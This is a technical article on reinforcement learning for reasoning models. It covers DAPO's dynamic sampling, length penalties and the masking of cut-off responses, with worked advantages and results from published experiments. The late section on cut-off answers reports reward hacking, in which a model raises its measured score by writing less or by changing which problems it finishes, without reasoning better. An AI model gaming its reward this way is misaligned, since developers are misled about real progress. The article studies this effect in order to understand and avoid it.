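The argument also applies only to the first gradient step after sampling. Unanimous groups contribute nothing to the gradient at any of *DAPO*'s 16 steps, but filtered and unfiltered runs have different parameters after the first step. Larger steps move token probabilities further, so clipping takes effect sooner.

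The rewards must also measure correctness alone. If they include a length penalty, a filter based only on correctness can discard groups with non-zero advantages, which removes those groups' contribution to the update.

A KL penalty or an entropy bonus, to which unanimous groups still contribute, causes a larger departure. Let R be the average reward part of the update from a mixed group, β the coefficient of the KL penalty, and K and K′ the average KL parts from all groups and from mixed groups:

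$$\text{unfiltered: } mR + \beta K \qquad\qquad \text{refilled: } R + \beta K'$$

The filter changes the penalty's weight relative to the reward term from β/m to β, where m is the share of mixed groups. If m falls from 80% to 25% during an unfiltered run, that weight rises from 1.25β to 4β with β unchanged.

He and colleagues filter unanimous groups because keeping them implicitly increases the weight of KL or entropy terms, which can make training less stable. Their final recipe omits the KL penalty, which had held back later gains, but keeps an entropy bonus. It averages the loss over only the tokens in mixed groups.

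Filtering also changes where a KL penalty acts, since K′ comes only from prompts with mixed groups. The penalty no longer discourages the model from changing how it answers questions it always gets right, which may or may not suit the developer.

*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* reports a test on 190 problems that were always or never solved, an extreme case with m close to zero. The KL penalty dominated the update even though its coefficient was only 0.001. At the start of such a run, the model is identical to its reference copy, so the penalty has no gradient either and the model barely changes. The experiment does not measure how much a KL penalty distorts an ordinary batch with many mixed groups.

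### Does the filter neglect rare correct answers?

Gan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Hard Prompts*, argue that dynamic sampling makes training less efficient on hard prompts. They prove that it multiplies the average advantage of correct responses by α₊ and that of wrong responses by α₋:

$$\alpha_+ = \frac{1}{1-p^{G-1}} \qquad\qquad \alpha_- = \frac{1}{1-(1-p)^{G-1}}$$

The proof works through one response at a time. If a response is wrong, the other G − 1 responses are also all wrong with probability (1 − p)^(G−1), and its advantage is then zero. The filter removes these zeros, so the average is divided by the share of cases that remains. For a correct response, the zeros come from groups in which all the others are also correct.

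At p = 0.1 and G = 8, α₊ is about 1.00 and α₋ about 1.92. Correct responses to such a hard prompt are almost never in all-correct groups, so the filter barely changes their average advantage. Wrong responses are often in all-wrong groups, so the filter nearly doubles the size of their average advantage. Gan and colleagues conclude that the model learns to avoid the wrong answers it has sampled instead of making good use of the rare correct ones.

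The theorem is right, but the conclusion does not follow because the filter also changes the number of correct and wrong responses. Discarding all-wrong groups removes many wrong responses and no correct ones, which raises the share of correct responses from 10% to 17.6%. The table shows both effects for this example.

| | All groups | Mixed groups only | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of correct responses | 10% | 17.6% | 1.76 |
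| Average advantage of a correct response | +2.09 | +2.09 | 1.00 |
| Total for correct responses, per 100 responses | +20.9 | +36.8 | 1.76 |
| Share of wrong responses | 90% | 82.4% | 0.92 |
| Average advantage of a wrong response | −0.23 | −0.45 | 1.92 |
| Total for wrong responses, per 100 responses | −20.9 | −36.8 | 1.76 |

At any pass rate and group size, both totals grow by a factor of 1/m, which is 1.76 for this prompt. The advantages in every group add up to zero, so a filter that keeps or discards whole groups cannot favour correct responses over wrong ones.

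Gan and colleagues nevertheless report large gains from the method they derived from this argument, DA3PO. It uses the *DAPO* recipe but multiplies the advantages of correct responses by a constant λ whenever fewer than half the responses in a group are correct. They trained two models for 200 steps on *DAPO*'s 17,000 mathematics problems, with groups of 16 and a limit of about 4,000 tokens per response. These are the average scores on seven mathematics benchmarks:

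| Method | Qwen3-4B-Base | Qwen3-8B-Base |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 33.7% | 37.7% |
| *DAPO* (λ = 1) | 34.6% | 41.5% |
| DA3PO, λ = 1.5 | 39.0% | 44.9% |
| DA3PO, λ = 2 | 39.6% | 46.9% |
| DA3PO, λ = 2.5 | 36.3% | 44.5% |

Some of the advantage of λ = 2 may come from selection. Gan and colleagues chose λ using the same seven benchmarks they use for the final results, and they report the best checkpoint of each run. They give no error bars or repeated runs. Their training curves on AIME 2024 show DA3PO ahead throughout, which makes a lucky checkpoint less likely but does not rule out a lucky run. Since every value of λ above 1 beat *DAPO* on both models, the amplification probably helped in this setting.

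DA3PO's correction may have helped for a reason unrelated to dynamic sampling, because it is much larger and broader than the supposed imbalance. At p = 0.1 and G = 16, the ratio between α₋ and α₊ is only 1.26, and it reaches 2 only when the pass rate falls to about 0.045. At a pass rate of 0.4 the two factors are practically equal, but DA3PO still doubles the advantages of correct responses in any group with fewer than eight correct out of 16.

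A more likely explanation is that DA3PO gives hard prompts more weight. Let S₊ and S₋ be the averages of s̄₊ and s̄₋ over many groups, and Δ the difference S₊ − S₋. A model's probabilities over all possible responses must add up to 1, which implies that pS₊ + (1 − p)S₋ = 0. It follows that S₊ = (1 − p)Δ, and that the amplified update averages

$$\sigma\,(\lambda S_+ - S_-) = \sigma\,\big[1 + (\lambda - 1)(1 - p)\big]\,\Delta$$

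where σ is the group's standard deviation. With λ = 2 and p = 0.1, the factor in square brackets is 1.9. On average, doubling the advantages of the correct responses has the same effect on the first gradient step as multiplying the whole group's update by 1.9. A developer could get a similar result by giving more weight to groups with fewer than half their responses correct, with or without dynamic sampling. Gan and colleagues did not test the amplification without dynamic sampling, which would help to separate the two explanations.

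Rare correct answers are also not always good examples to learn from, because some may be lucky guesses. In one experiment in *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs*, a model trained repeatedly on a single hard geometry problem received a reward for stating the right answer with no working. Over 58 steps, its average response shrank from 511 tokens to 46, and its accuracy on the MATH-500 benchmark fell from 65% to 48%. Training on one problem exaggerates the effect, but larger sets of hard problems also gave poor results. Three models trained only on problems they had failed in all eight initial attempts scored 1.1 to 11.2 points lower than the same models trained on the full set.

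### What the *DAPO* ablation measures

Gan and colleagues describe dynamic sampling as the largest contributor to *DAPO*'s gains over GRPO. Their claim rests on a table in *DAPO* that lists the AIME 2024 score as each technique was added in turn.

| Recipe | AIME 2024 score | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Plain GRPO | 30% | – |
| + overlong filtering | 36% | +6 |
| + Clip-Higher | 38% | +2 |
| + soft overlong punishment | 41% | +3 |
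| + token-level loss | 42% | +1 |
| + dynamic sampling | 50% | +8 |

Clip-Higher raises the upper clipping margin from 0.2 to 0.28, which lets the probabilities of unlikely tokens grow faster. Token-level loss weights every token in the batch equally, whereas plain GRPO first averages over each response, which gives each token in a long response less weight.

All the runs trained Qwen2.5-32B, a base model with no prior reinforcement learning for reasoning, at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶. For the final scores, the model answered each of the 30 AIME problems 32 times, giving 960 answers. Random variation in these answers alone adds a standard error of at most 1.6 points to each score, which could explain the 1-point gain from token-level loss but not the 8-point gain from dynamic sampling.

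Two runs of the same recipe can end with different scores because they sample different responses and use the prompts in a different order. The table has one score per recipe and no estimate of this variation. The 2-point difference in verl's reproduction is a reason to be cautious about the size of the effect.

The measured gain from each technique also depends on which techniques were already in place, and the table covers only six of the 32 possible combinations of the five techniques. Dynamic sampling was added last. It might have gained less if added first, when the runs still penalised cut-off responses, or more, if some of its benefit overlaps with that of the other techniques. *DAPO* also compares training curves with and without dynamic sampling in a baseline setting, where the run with it reached the same accuracy in fewer steps. This supports a benefit outside the full recipe,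 but it does not show how much of the 8 points is due to dynamic sampling alone.

Some or all of the gain in the table could also come from the additional responses per update, because dynamic sampling is equivalent to a larger unfiltered batch with a longer step. Running the preceding recipe with more prompts per step and an adjusted learning rate would test this, but the ablation does not include such a run.

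The full recipe has also produced smaller gains elsewhere. In experiments by Gan and colleagues, *DAPO* beat GRPO on AIME 2024 by 3.7 points with a 4-billion-parameter model and 6.0 points with an 8-billion-parameter one, compared with 20 points in the original table. Their models were smaller and their length limit much shorter, so the results do not contradict each other, but developers can't count on the original gain carrying over.

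### The cost of refilling

If m is the share of mixed groups, replacing unanimous groups with new ones from the pool requires sampling at least 1/m times as many responses per update. The training set also runs out faster. Without a filter, *DAPO*'s 17,000 problems fill about 33 batches of 512 problems per pass. If half the groups are unanimous, they fill about 17.

Dynamic sampling generates more responses, but *DAPO* reports that it had no significant effect on total training time and that the model converged sooner because it needed fewer steps. In that system, the longest responses largely determine how long a round takes, so adding prompts to the same round uses processors that would otherwise be idle. This saving depends on spare capacity, and it shrinks when the program needs another round and must wait for a new set of long responses.

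The overhead was higher in *MR-IQA-2* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026), which trains models to judge image quality. Under GRPO, 3,282 of its 20,832 groups (15.75%) had no variation in reward. Switching to *DAPO*'s resampling removed these groups from the updates but required 1.87 times as many responses and increased the time per pass through the data by 39.5%, from 0.81 to 1.13 hours.

In return, the model's ratings matched human ratings slightly better. Averaged over six image collections, the correlation rose from 0.829 to 0.835, and the average error fell from 0.878 to 0.740. These figures come from single runs of a 2-billion-parameter model. Li and colleagues decided that the extra time was too long, especially for larger models, and used GRPO for their final system.

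The number of additional responses is surprisingly high. If 15.75% of groups are unusable, replacing them one at a time should take only 1.19 times as many responses. Resampling in whole rounds could explain part of the difference, since it generates more groups than the batch needs. The share of unusable groups may also have been higher in the run with resampling, because its model developed differently. Either way, a developer who estimates the number of additional responses from the share of unanimous groups in an ordinary GRPO run may underestimate it. The task also differs from mathematics because its rewards are graded, so two good responses can receive slightly different scores.

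Bay and Yearick found an even larger overhead in a simulation without a language model. They represented each of 6,000 prompts by an adjustable pass rate, with starting values drawn from Big-Math, and ran 150 steps with groups of eight. Resampling unanimous groups took 3.5 times as much sampling as plain GRPO. The share of unanimous groups rose towards 100% as the simulated model mastered the prompts, so most of the extra sampling came from prompts with pass rates near 0 or 1.

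That figure is probably too high for *DAPO*'s own procedure. Every prompt in the simulation receives an update at every step, so resampling appears to mean trying the same prompt again. At a pass rate of 0.99, finding a mixed group this way takes an average of 13 groups of eight, whereas a refill from the pool would usually move on to a prompt whose outcome is less certain. Resampling did give the fastest improvement on the quarter of prompts that were hardest at the start, but it also gives those prompts extra weight, so this is not evidence for refilling from a pool.

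## Choosing how to treat answers cut off at the length limit

Counting a cut-off response as wrong can give GRPO a false signal, whereas a unanimous group gives it none. *DAPO* describes this as reward noise, because the reward no longer distinguishes bad reasoning from excessive length.

Developers choose among five treatments, which differ in what happens to the cut-off response and in whether it affects the advantages of the other responses in its group.

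| Treatment | Effect on a cut-off response | Responses used for the group's mean and standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Mark as wrong | Gets the reward of a wrong answer | All |
| Mask before the mean | Has no effect on the loss | Finished ones only |
| Mask after the mean | Has no effect on the loss | All, with cut-off ones counted as wrong |
| Soft overlong punishment | Gets the reward of a wrong answer and the full length penalty | All, with length penalties included |
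| Conditional masking | Has no effect if it passes certain tests, and otherwise counts as wrong | All, with cut-off ones counted as wrong |

In *DAPO* and most library manuals, "overlong filtering" can mean masking cut-off answers either before or after computing the group's mean reward. The difference is easy to miss in a configuration file, but it changes every advantage in the group.

### Marking and masking

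He and colleagues give exact formulas for both kinds of masking. With R as the set of rewards used for comparison, the advantage of response i is

$$A_i = \begin{cases} \dfrac{r_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)} & \text{if response } i \text{ finished} \\[6pt] 0 & \text{if it was cut off} \end{cases}$$

R contains only the rewards of finished responses if masking happens before the mean is computed. If masking happens afterward, R contains all the rewards in the group, with zeros for the cut-off responses.

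If a group of eight has three correct responses, two wrong ones and three cut off, counting the cut-off responses as wrong gives a mean reward of 3/8 and a standard deviation of 0.484. Excluding them gives a mean of 3/5 and a standard deviation of 0.490.

| Treatment | Each correct response | Each wrong response | Each cut-off response | Sum of all eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mark as wrong | +1.29 | −0.77 | −0.77 | 0 |
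| Mask after the mean | +1.29 | −0.77 | 0 | +2.32 |
| Mask before the mean | +0.82 | −1.22 | 0 | 0 |

Masking after computing the mean leaves the finished responses' advantages unchanged and removes three negative ones, so the advantages no longer sum to zero. Masking before computing the mean compares finished responses only with each other. Correct responses make up a larger share of this smaller group, so their advantages shrink and those of wrong responses become more negative.

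The surplus of +2.32 makes finished responses more probable as a class and unfinished ones less probable. Masking cut-off responses after computing the group mean therefore still discourages long responses, even though no cut-off response enters the loss.

Let q be the probability that a response finishes within the limit, and let a be the accuracy of the responses that finish. He and colleagues point out that when cut-off responses count as wrong, the average reward on a prompt is qa. In the example, 5/8 of the responses finished and 3/5 of those were correct, so the average reward was 3/8. The model can raise this reward by answering more accurately or by finishing more often.

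Let ∇a and ∇q be the directions in which the model's parameters must move to raise a and q fastest. Without clipping or division by the standard deviation, the average update per response in a large group is

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{mark as wrong:}\quad & q\,\nabla a + a\,\nabla q \\
\text{mask after the mean:}\quad & q\,\nabla a + (1-q)\,a\,\nabla q \\
\text{mask before the mean:}\quad & q\,\nabla a
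\end{aligned}$$

The top line is the product rule applied to qa. Masking after the mean multiplies the ∇q term, which pushes the model towards finishing, by 1 − q, the share of responses that hit the length limit. With the example's numbers, the coefficient of ∇q falls from 0.6 to 0.225, and it keeps falling as more responses finish. Masking before the mean removes the ∇q term, because the advantages of the finished responses sum to zero. The chance of finishing can still drift as a changes, since the same parameters control both, but no term in the reward part of the loss corrects this drift.

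Marking truncated answers as wrong suits a developer who wants shorter responses. Masking them before computing the group's mean reward suits a developer who doesn't want the length limit to influence style. The next section looks at the evidence on whether pursuing either goal improves accuracy.

### Zero advantage or no tokens

A program can mask a response in two ways, with different side effects. The first, used in He and colleagues' formulas, is to set the response's advantage to zero. Its tokens stay in the batch, so they still count when the program averages the loss over tokens, and an entropy bonus or KL penalty still acts on them. The second is to remove the tokens from the loss altogether.

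Cut-off responses are the longest in the batch, so this choice can change the step size a lot. Suppose the limit is 8,000 tokens and the five finished responses in the example average 4,000. The finished responses then contain 20,000 tokens and the three cut-off ones contain 24,000. Dividing by 20,000 instead of 44,000 makes the group's update 2.2 times as large.

Length also matters when cut-off responses count as wrong. Each token in a cut-off response gets the same −0.77 as a token in a finished wrong answer, but the cut-off responses are twice as long. Under *DAPO*'s token-level loss, the three cut-off responses therefore supply 75% of the group's total negative weight. Averaging within each response first would reduce their share to 60%.

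### Soft overlong punishment

Masking withholds judgement on responses that reach the limit. Soft overlong punishment warns the model before it gets there, by subtracting a penalty from the reward of any response that comes close. If L is the response's length, *DAPO* adds this term to the reward:

$$R_{\text{length}} = \begin{cases} 0 & L \le L_{\max} - L_{\text{cache}} \\[4pt] \dfrac{(L_{\max} - L_{\text{cache}}) - L}{L_{\text{cache}}} & L_{\max} - L_{\text{cache}} < L \le L_{\max} \\[8pt] -1 & L > L_{\max} \end{cases}$$

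In *DAPO*'s experiments, L_max was 20,480 tokens and L_cache was 4,096. The penalty starts after 16,384 tokens and grows by about 0.00024 with each additional token, reaching −0.5 at 18,432 and −1 at 20,480. Because generation also stops at 20,480, no response is longer than L_max, and cut-off responses get their −1 from the middle case of the penalty formula.

The settings are easy to get wrong by 4,096 tokens. *DAPO* calls 16,384 the "expected maximum length", but a developer who enters that number as L_max starts the penalty at 12,288. A June 2025 version of the guide to verl's *DAPO* recipe says the penalty starts once a response exceeds `max_response_length`, which its example sets to 20,480. But the guide's code subtracts the 4,096-token buffer first, so the penalty starts at 16,384, as intended.

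The effect of a length penalty also depends on the scale of the correctness reward. *DAPO* gives +1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. Its length penalty reduces the total reward for a correct answer just below the limit to about 0, still well above the −1 for a short wrong answer. A cut-off response gets −2. Many other recipes use 1 and 0, which halves the gap, so the same penalty has twice the relative weight and a correct answer near the limit scores no better than a short wrong one.

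The advantages below are for the group with three correct, two wrong and three cut-off responses, assuming all the finished responses are under 16,384 tokens.

| Rewards | Correct | Wrong | Cut off |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 and −1, full penalty | +1.23 | −0.28 | −1.04 |
| 1 and 0, full penalty | +1.15 | 0 | −1.15 |
| 1 and 0, half penalty | +1.23 | −0.28 | −1.04 |

With rewards of 1 and 0 and the full penalty, the two wrong answers happen to score the group's mean, so the model learns nothing from them. Setting `penalty_factor` to 0.5 instead of 1.0 in verl halves the penalty, which restores *DAPO*'s ratio of penalty to reward range.

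### Masking only some cut-off responses

A response may reach the limit because the problem needs more steps or because the model is repeating the same sentence. Full masking treats both alike and leaves the loop unpunished. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Training Bottlenecks*, describe a narrower mask for training coding models. It applies to a response only if all of these conditions hold:

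- The response has reached the maximum length.
- Its answer is correct or incomplete, as opposed to complete and wrong.
- Its final 128 tokens differ from the 128 before them.
- A random draw selects it, which happens with probability ρ.

The program computes all the advantages first, counting incomplete responses as wrong, and then sets the advantage of each selected response to zero. This is masking after the mean, restricted to a subset:

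$$A_i' = A_i \cdot \left(1 - \mathbb{1}\left[\,L_i = L_{\max} \,\wedge\, \text{not incorrect} \,\wedge\, \text{not repeating} \,\wedge\, u_i < \rho\,\right]\right)$$

Here u_i is a random number between 0 and 1, and the bracket equals 1 when every condition holds. On average, the random draw multiplies the penalty by 1 − ρ. With ρ = 0.3, a qualifying response whose advantage would have been −0.77 keeps that value in 70% of cases and gets zero in the rest, for an average of −0.54. Multiplying its advantage by 0.7 every time would have the same average effect on the first gradient step, with less noise.

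Taken literally, the repetition test recognises a loop only if the length of the repeated passage divides 128 exactly. It would miss a 50-token paragraph repeated until the limit, because the two blocks it compares would start at different points in the paragraph. Comparing the ending with earlier text at many offsets would catch such loops.

The condition on correctness can also affect a response that contains a complete, correct program but still reaches the limit, for instance because the model kept writing afterwards. If the draw selects that response, its positive advantage is set to zero. A developer who only wants to avoid penalizing unfinished reasoning can restrict the mask to incomplete responses.

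### How the length penalty interacts with the group filter

Suppose all eight responses to a prompt are correct, but one of them, at 18,432 tokens, loses 0.5 to the length penalty. A filter that tests accuracy discards the group because every answer is correct, while a filter that tests reward keeps it because the rewards differ. If the group is kept, division by the standard deviation gives the long response an advantage of −2.65 and the others +0.38. A group with seven correct answers and one incorrect one would get the same values, so training pushes the model away from the long correct answer as strongly as it would from an incorrect one.

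The size of the penalty doesn't matter here, because dividing by the standard deviation scales any difference in reward, however small, to the same size. A response that exceeds 16,384 tokens by one token loses only 0.00024, but if the other seven are correct and shorter, its advantage is still −2.65.

NVIDIA's *An In-depth Walkthrough of GRPO in NeMo RL*, the manual for its training library, describes optional limits on advantages for groups whose rewards barely differ, with −5 and +5 as example values. These limits would not help here because no advantage in a group of G responses can exceed √(G − 1) in size, so limits of ±5 have no effect on groups of 26 or fewer.

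Leaving out the division helps. With *DAPO*'s rewards of +1 and −1, the long correct response would get an advantage of −0.44, while a wrong answer among seven correct ones would get −1.75. *GRPO Trainer*, the manual page for GRPO in Hugging Face's TRL library, lists this option as `scale_rewards=False`. Dividing by the standard deviation of the whole batch also preserves the ratio between these two advantages.

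Normalising each reward separately makes the problem worse. NVIDIA's library includes this method, called GDPO, which divides the correctness reward and the length penalty by their own standard deviations before adding them. If one correct response in a group of four correct and four wrong responses exceeds the threshold by a token, its advantage stays at about +1.00 under ordinary GRPO. Under GDPO with equal weights, correctness contributes +1.00 and length −2.65, for a total of −1.65 before a final rescaling across the batch. The length component should therefore have a small weight when GDPO is combined with soft overlong punishment.

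When every answer in a group is wrong, a length penalty can make some of the wrong answers more likely. If five responses finish with wrong answers and three are cut off at the length limit, *DAPO* gives them rewards of −1 and −2 respectively. A filter based on reward keeps the group, and the five finished answers each get an advantage of +0.77 because they were shorter. A filter based on accuracy prevents this by discarding the group.

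However, filtering on accuracy means that the length penalty can act only in groups that contain both right and wrong answers. If the model always solves a prompt but takes 19,000 tokens each time, the filter removes that prompt's groups before the update, and the model gets no direct pressure to be briefer on it. A developer who wants that pressure can keep these groups, but should then stop dividing by the group's standard deviation.

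### How masking interacts with the group filter

Masking cut-off responses before computing the group's mean reward can leave a group with no training signal after it has passed the filter. If five responses are correct and three are cut off, the group accuracy is 5/8 and an accuracy filter accepts the group. Masking then leaves only the five correct responses, whose rewards are equal, so their advantages are all zero. The group takes up a place in the batch without contributing anything, even though the refill loop has counted it as useful.

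Masking the cut-off responses after computing the mean gives each correct response in the same group an advantage of +0.77 and leaves no negative advantages. The model learns to produce more finished, correct responses but gets no example of what to avoid.

Masking cut-off responses before computing the group mean also leaves fewer responses to compare, so more groups become unanimous. If finished responses are correct 60% of the time, a group of eight is unanimous in less than 2% of cases when all eight finish, but in 28% of cases when only three finish. A low length limit can therefore waste many groups even on prompts of moderate difficulty.

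When all eight responses are cut off, the group accuracy is 0, so every accuracy filter discards the group as all wrong, whatever the masking setting. But the model may be able to solve the prompt with more tokens. A method that predicts difficulty from past results, or retires prompts after repeated failures, would count this group as evidence that the prompt is too hard unless it records cut-off responses separately from wrong ones.

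Such groups can also cause software errors. Masking the cut-off responses before computing the mean leaves no rewards to average. Many numerical libraries then return an undefined value, which can spread through the whole update. A group with only one finished response can cause problems too, because its standard deviation is zero, or undefined if the program divides by one less than the number of responses. The program should set every advantage to zero whenever fewer than two responses remain after masking.

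### Using masking and the soft penalty together

Some published configurations use both overlong filtering and soft overlong punishment. The length penalty then grows as a response nears the limit and disappears when the response reaches it. With a limit of 20,480 tokens, a correct answer that finishes at 20,400 has its reward cut from 1 to 0.02, and a wrong one from −1 to −1.98. If the response runs on for another 80 tokens and reaches the limit, the filter masks it and it gets no penalty. Training therefore discourages finishing just before the limit more than it discourages failing to finish.

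If the mask is applied after the group mean is computed, the penalty on cut-off responses still affects the rest of the group. In the example with three cut-off responses, their rewards of −2 lower the mean, and the sum of the remaining advantages rises from +2.32 to +3.13. Masking before computing the mean avoids this effect but doesn't remove the jump at the limit.

According to the guide to verl's recipe, whose contributors also worked on *DAPO*, most of *DAPO*'s experiments, including the best run, left out overlong filtering because it overlaps with the length penalty, and the recipe does not implement the filtering. *DAPO*'s own table of successive improvements includes both techniques, which makes the combination look standard.

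Hugging Face's *Paper Index* nevertheless enables both in a configuration meant to reproduce *DAPO*'s setting. As of August 2026, TRL also had no dynamic sampling, so no filter in that configuration removes all-correct groups in which one response is too long. By default, TRL adds the rewards together and divides by the group's standard deviation. A run with these settings can therefore train on length alone when every response to a prompt is correct, whereas *DAPO*'s filter prevents this.

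### What each recipe and library tests

*DAPO*'s group filter uses the number of correct answers, not the reward, so the length penalty cannot affect it. A cut-off response with no final answer does not count as correct. *DAPO* specifies that overlong filtering masks the loss of cut-off responses, but does not specify whether their rewards count toward the group mean.

Like *DAPO*, verl's example configuration filters groups by accuracy, but some other implementations filter by reward. The *DAPO* page of the ms-swift manual describes a filter that skips groups whose rewards have zero standard deviation. Its recommended settings include the soft penalty as a reward function, so if the filter counts that penalty as part of the reward, it would keep an all-correct group with one long response. He and colleagues keep every group with at least one non-zero advantage, a test that also depends on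 the full reward.

*ReToolSQL* keeps a group only if the standard deviation of execution correctness within it is at least 0.000001. If applied as described, this filter discards groups whose responses all score the same on execution correctness before the recipe's additional rewards can provide a training signal.

The manuals give these settings for cut-off responses:

| Library | Masking | Role in the group mean | Soft punishment |
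|---|---|---|---|
| NeMo RL | `overlong_filtering`, off by default | Cut-off responses stay in the mean | – |
| TRL | `mask_truncated_completions`, off by default | Not specified | `get_soft_overlong_punishment` |
| ms-swift | `overlong_filter`, on in the recommended *DAPO* settings | Not specified | `soft_overlong` |
| verl's *DAPO* recipe | Not implemented | Cut-off responses stay in the mean | `overlong_buffer` |

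Only NVIDIA's manual states explicitly that masked responses remain in the comparison, so its option masks after the mean is computed. A developer using TRL or ms-swift can check whether cut-off responses count towards the mean by running the advantage calculation on the group with three correct, two wrong and three cut-off responses, with rewards of 1 and 0 and no length penalty. The correct responses get +1.29 if the cut-off ones are included in the mean and +0.82 if they are not. If the software calculates the standard deviation by dividing by one less than the number of responses, these values are +1.21 and +0.73.

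### A safe order of operations

Most of these problems arise because the filter and the advantage calculation use different sets of responses. The following order keeps them consistent.

1. Label every raw response as correct, wrong or cut off, and save the label with the length.
2. Decide which responses to compare. For masking before the mean, remove the cut-off ones now. For the other treatments, keep them and count them as wrong.
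3. Check that the responses being compared include at least one correct and one wrong. Discard the group if they do not, and draw a replacement if the recipe uses dynamic sampling.
4. Add any length penalty to the rewards of the groups that remain.
5. Compute the mean, the standard deviation and the advantages.
6. Apply masking after the mean, or conditional masking, to the selected responses.
7. Count the tokens that remain in the loss, and use that number when averaging over tokens.

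Labeling each response as correct, wrong or unfinished preserves the difference between a wrong answer and an unfinished one, which the reward does not record. The label should depend on whether the response contains the end-of-text marker, as in NVIDIA's library. A test based on length alone would also mislabel as unfinished a response that ended on the last permitted token. Agents need a further check because they can run out of turns. *ReToolSQL* allows eight turns, and a length-based mask would treat an agent that used them all without answering as wrong rather than unfinished.

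Removing cut-off responses before checking for unanimity ensures that every group in the batch has a signal. Adding the length penalty after the check ensures that a group with unanimous accuracy is still filtered out when its responses differ in length. The penalty must still be added before the group's mean reward is computed, or it would not affect the comparison between responses.

The group check needs only the answers, so it can run before the training program computes token probabilities for the update. *ReToolSQL* runs the check first to avoid computing these probabilities for groups it will discard.

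A few artificial groups are enough to test an implementation. The table shows the expected results for groups of eight responses, with the soft penalty on only in the last row. In each pair of numbers, the first is the advantage of each correct response and the second is the advantage of each cut-off response.

| Group | Mark as wrong | Mask before the mean | Mask after the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
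| 5 correct, 3 cut off | +0.77, −1.29 | Discard | +0.77, 0 |
| 1 correct, 7 cut off | +2.65, −0.38 | Discard | +2.65, 0 |
| 5 wrong, 3 cut off | Discard | Discard | Discard |
| 8 cut off | Discard | Discard | Discard |
| 8 correct, one with a length penalty | Discard | Discard | Discard |

If the program masks unfinished responses before computing the mean, it discards a correct response when the other seven in the group are unfinished, because there is no other finished response to compare it with. On a hard prompt, that response may be the only correct answer the model produces in many steps.

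## Deciding when to ignore cut-off answers: the experiments

A model that earns no reward for unfinished answers can score higher by writing less, without reasoning any better. Shorter answers raise q, the probability of finishing, so the average reward qa rises even if a, the accuracy of finished answers, stays the same.

He and colleagues used this product to explain the first training stage of Skywork-OR1-Math-7B, which began with about 40% of its responses cut off at 8,000 tokens. Over the first 100 steps, training accuracy rose, mostly because the share of cut-off responses dropped steeply, while the accuracy of finished responses fell sharply. After that, finished responses slowly became more accurate.

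Finished accuracy can fall even if the model's reasoning has not got worse. Suppose 60% of responses finish and 80% of those are correct, which gives a training accuracy of 48%. The model then learns to finish the other 40%, but gets only 40% of them right because they come from harder problems. Finished accuracy falls to 64% and training accuracy rises to 64%, although the original answers have not changed. Finished accuracy can also rise when more responses hit the limit, because the ones that still finish come mostly from easy problems.

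### Three treatments at 8,000 tokens

He and colleagues tested whether masking would make the model improve its answers instead of shortening them. They started from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which had been trained on reasoning written by R1, and trained it further with 256 prompts per batch, 16 responses per prompt and the same 8,000-token limit. The three runs differed only in how they treated cut-off responses.

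| Treatment | Share of responses cut off | Training accuracy | Accuracy of finished responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mark as wrong | Fell | Rose | Fell sharply early on |
| Mask after the mean | Between the other two | Rose | Fell sharply early on |
| Mask before the mean | Rose steadily | Fell | Rose |

The order matches the update formulas in the previous section, where only masking before computing the mean fully removes the incentive to finish. With this masking, if longer reasoning is more accurate, training favors longer responses and does not penalize those that exceed the length limit.

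He et al. describe what happens when cut-off answers are masked before computing the group mean as reward hacking, in which a model raises its measured score without the intended improvement. Accuracy on finished answers could have risen at least partly because the mix of problems the model finished changed.

All three models reached the same accuracy on AIME 2024, with a test limit of 32,000 tokens and 32 attempts per problem. He and colleagues published this result as curves, so small differences are hard to see, and sampling noise could also hide them. *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports a standard deviation of 1.2 points for AIME 2024 scores averaged over 32 attempts. The difference between two such scores has a standard deviation of about 1.7 points, so the experiment could have missed a real effect of one or two points.

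Marking cut-off responses as wrong greatly reduced the compute the model needed to answer a question. In the full training of Skywork-OR1-Math-7B, the 8,000-token stage shortened answers from about 12,500 tokens to 5,400, measured with a 32,000-token limit, while accuracy on AIME 2024 stayed about the same. Later stages with higher limits increased both length and accuracy. He et al. therefore left masking out of their final recipe.

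Another experiment tested whether the short first stage limited the model's later accuracy. One run limited responses to 8,000 tokens for 540 steps and then to 16,000, while another used the 16,000 limit throughout. Both levelled off at about 60% on AIME 2024, and the staged run took about 100 fewer hours to train over 1,000 steps.

### Raising the limit from 8,000 to 32,000 tokens

Liu, Yang and colleagues trained another 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics in four stages, with limits of about 8,000, 16,000, 24,000 and 32,000 tokens. At each stage, they trained two copies from the same starting point, one with masking and one without, and tested both with a limit of 32,000 tokens.

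About 30% of responses exceeded the limit at the start of the 8,000-token stage, and masking clearly helped on AIME 2024 and 2025. The benefit was smaller at 16,000 tokens and almost gone at 24,000. At 32,000, the model trained without masking did better. The scores below are from the 32,000-token stage, averaged over 64 attempts per problem for AIME and 8 for LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming problems.

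| Benchmark | Masked, tested at 32,000 | Not masked, tested at 32,000 | Masked, tested at 64,000 | Not masked, tested at 64,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 70.2% | 71.4% | 72.4% | 73.0% |
| AIME 2025 | 62.3% | 63.5% | 64.5% | 64.8% |
| LiveCodeBench v5 | 52.0% | 53.5% | 53.5% | 54.5% |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | 45.1% | 48.0% | 45.7% | 48.7% |

Liu, Yang and colleagues attribute the advantage at 32,000 tokens to shorter answers, which are more likely to fit within the limit. The AIME scores support this. Doubling the test limit raised the masked model's scores by 2.2 points on both sets and the other model's by 1.6 and 1.3 points. The remaining gaps of 0.6 and 0.3 points are within sampling noise.

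Answer length explains the programming results less well, because the gap on LiveCodeBench v6 is about 3 points at both test-time length limits. Both models trained only on mathematics in this stage, and each score comes from a single training run, so the gap could be due to chance differences between the runs. The result also conflicts with DeepCoder, a 2025 coding-model project, which concluded that masking helps when the model has 64,000 tokens at test time.

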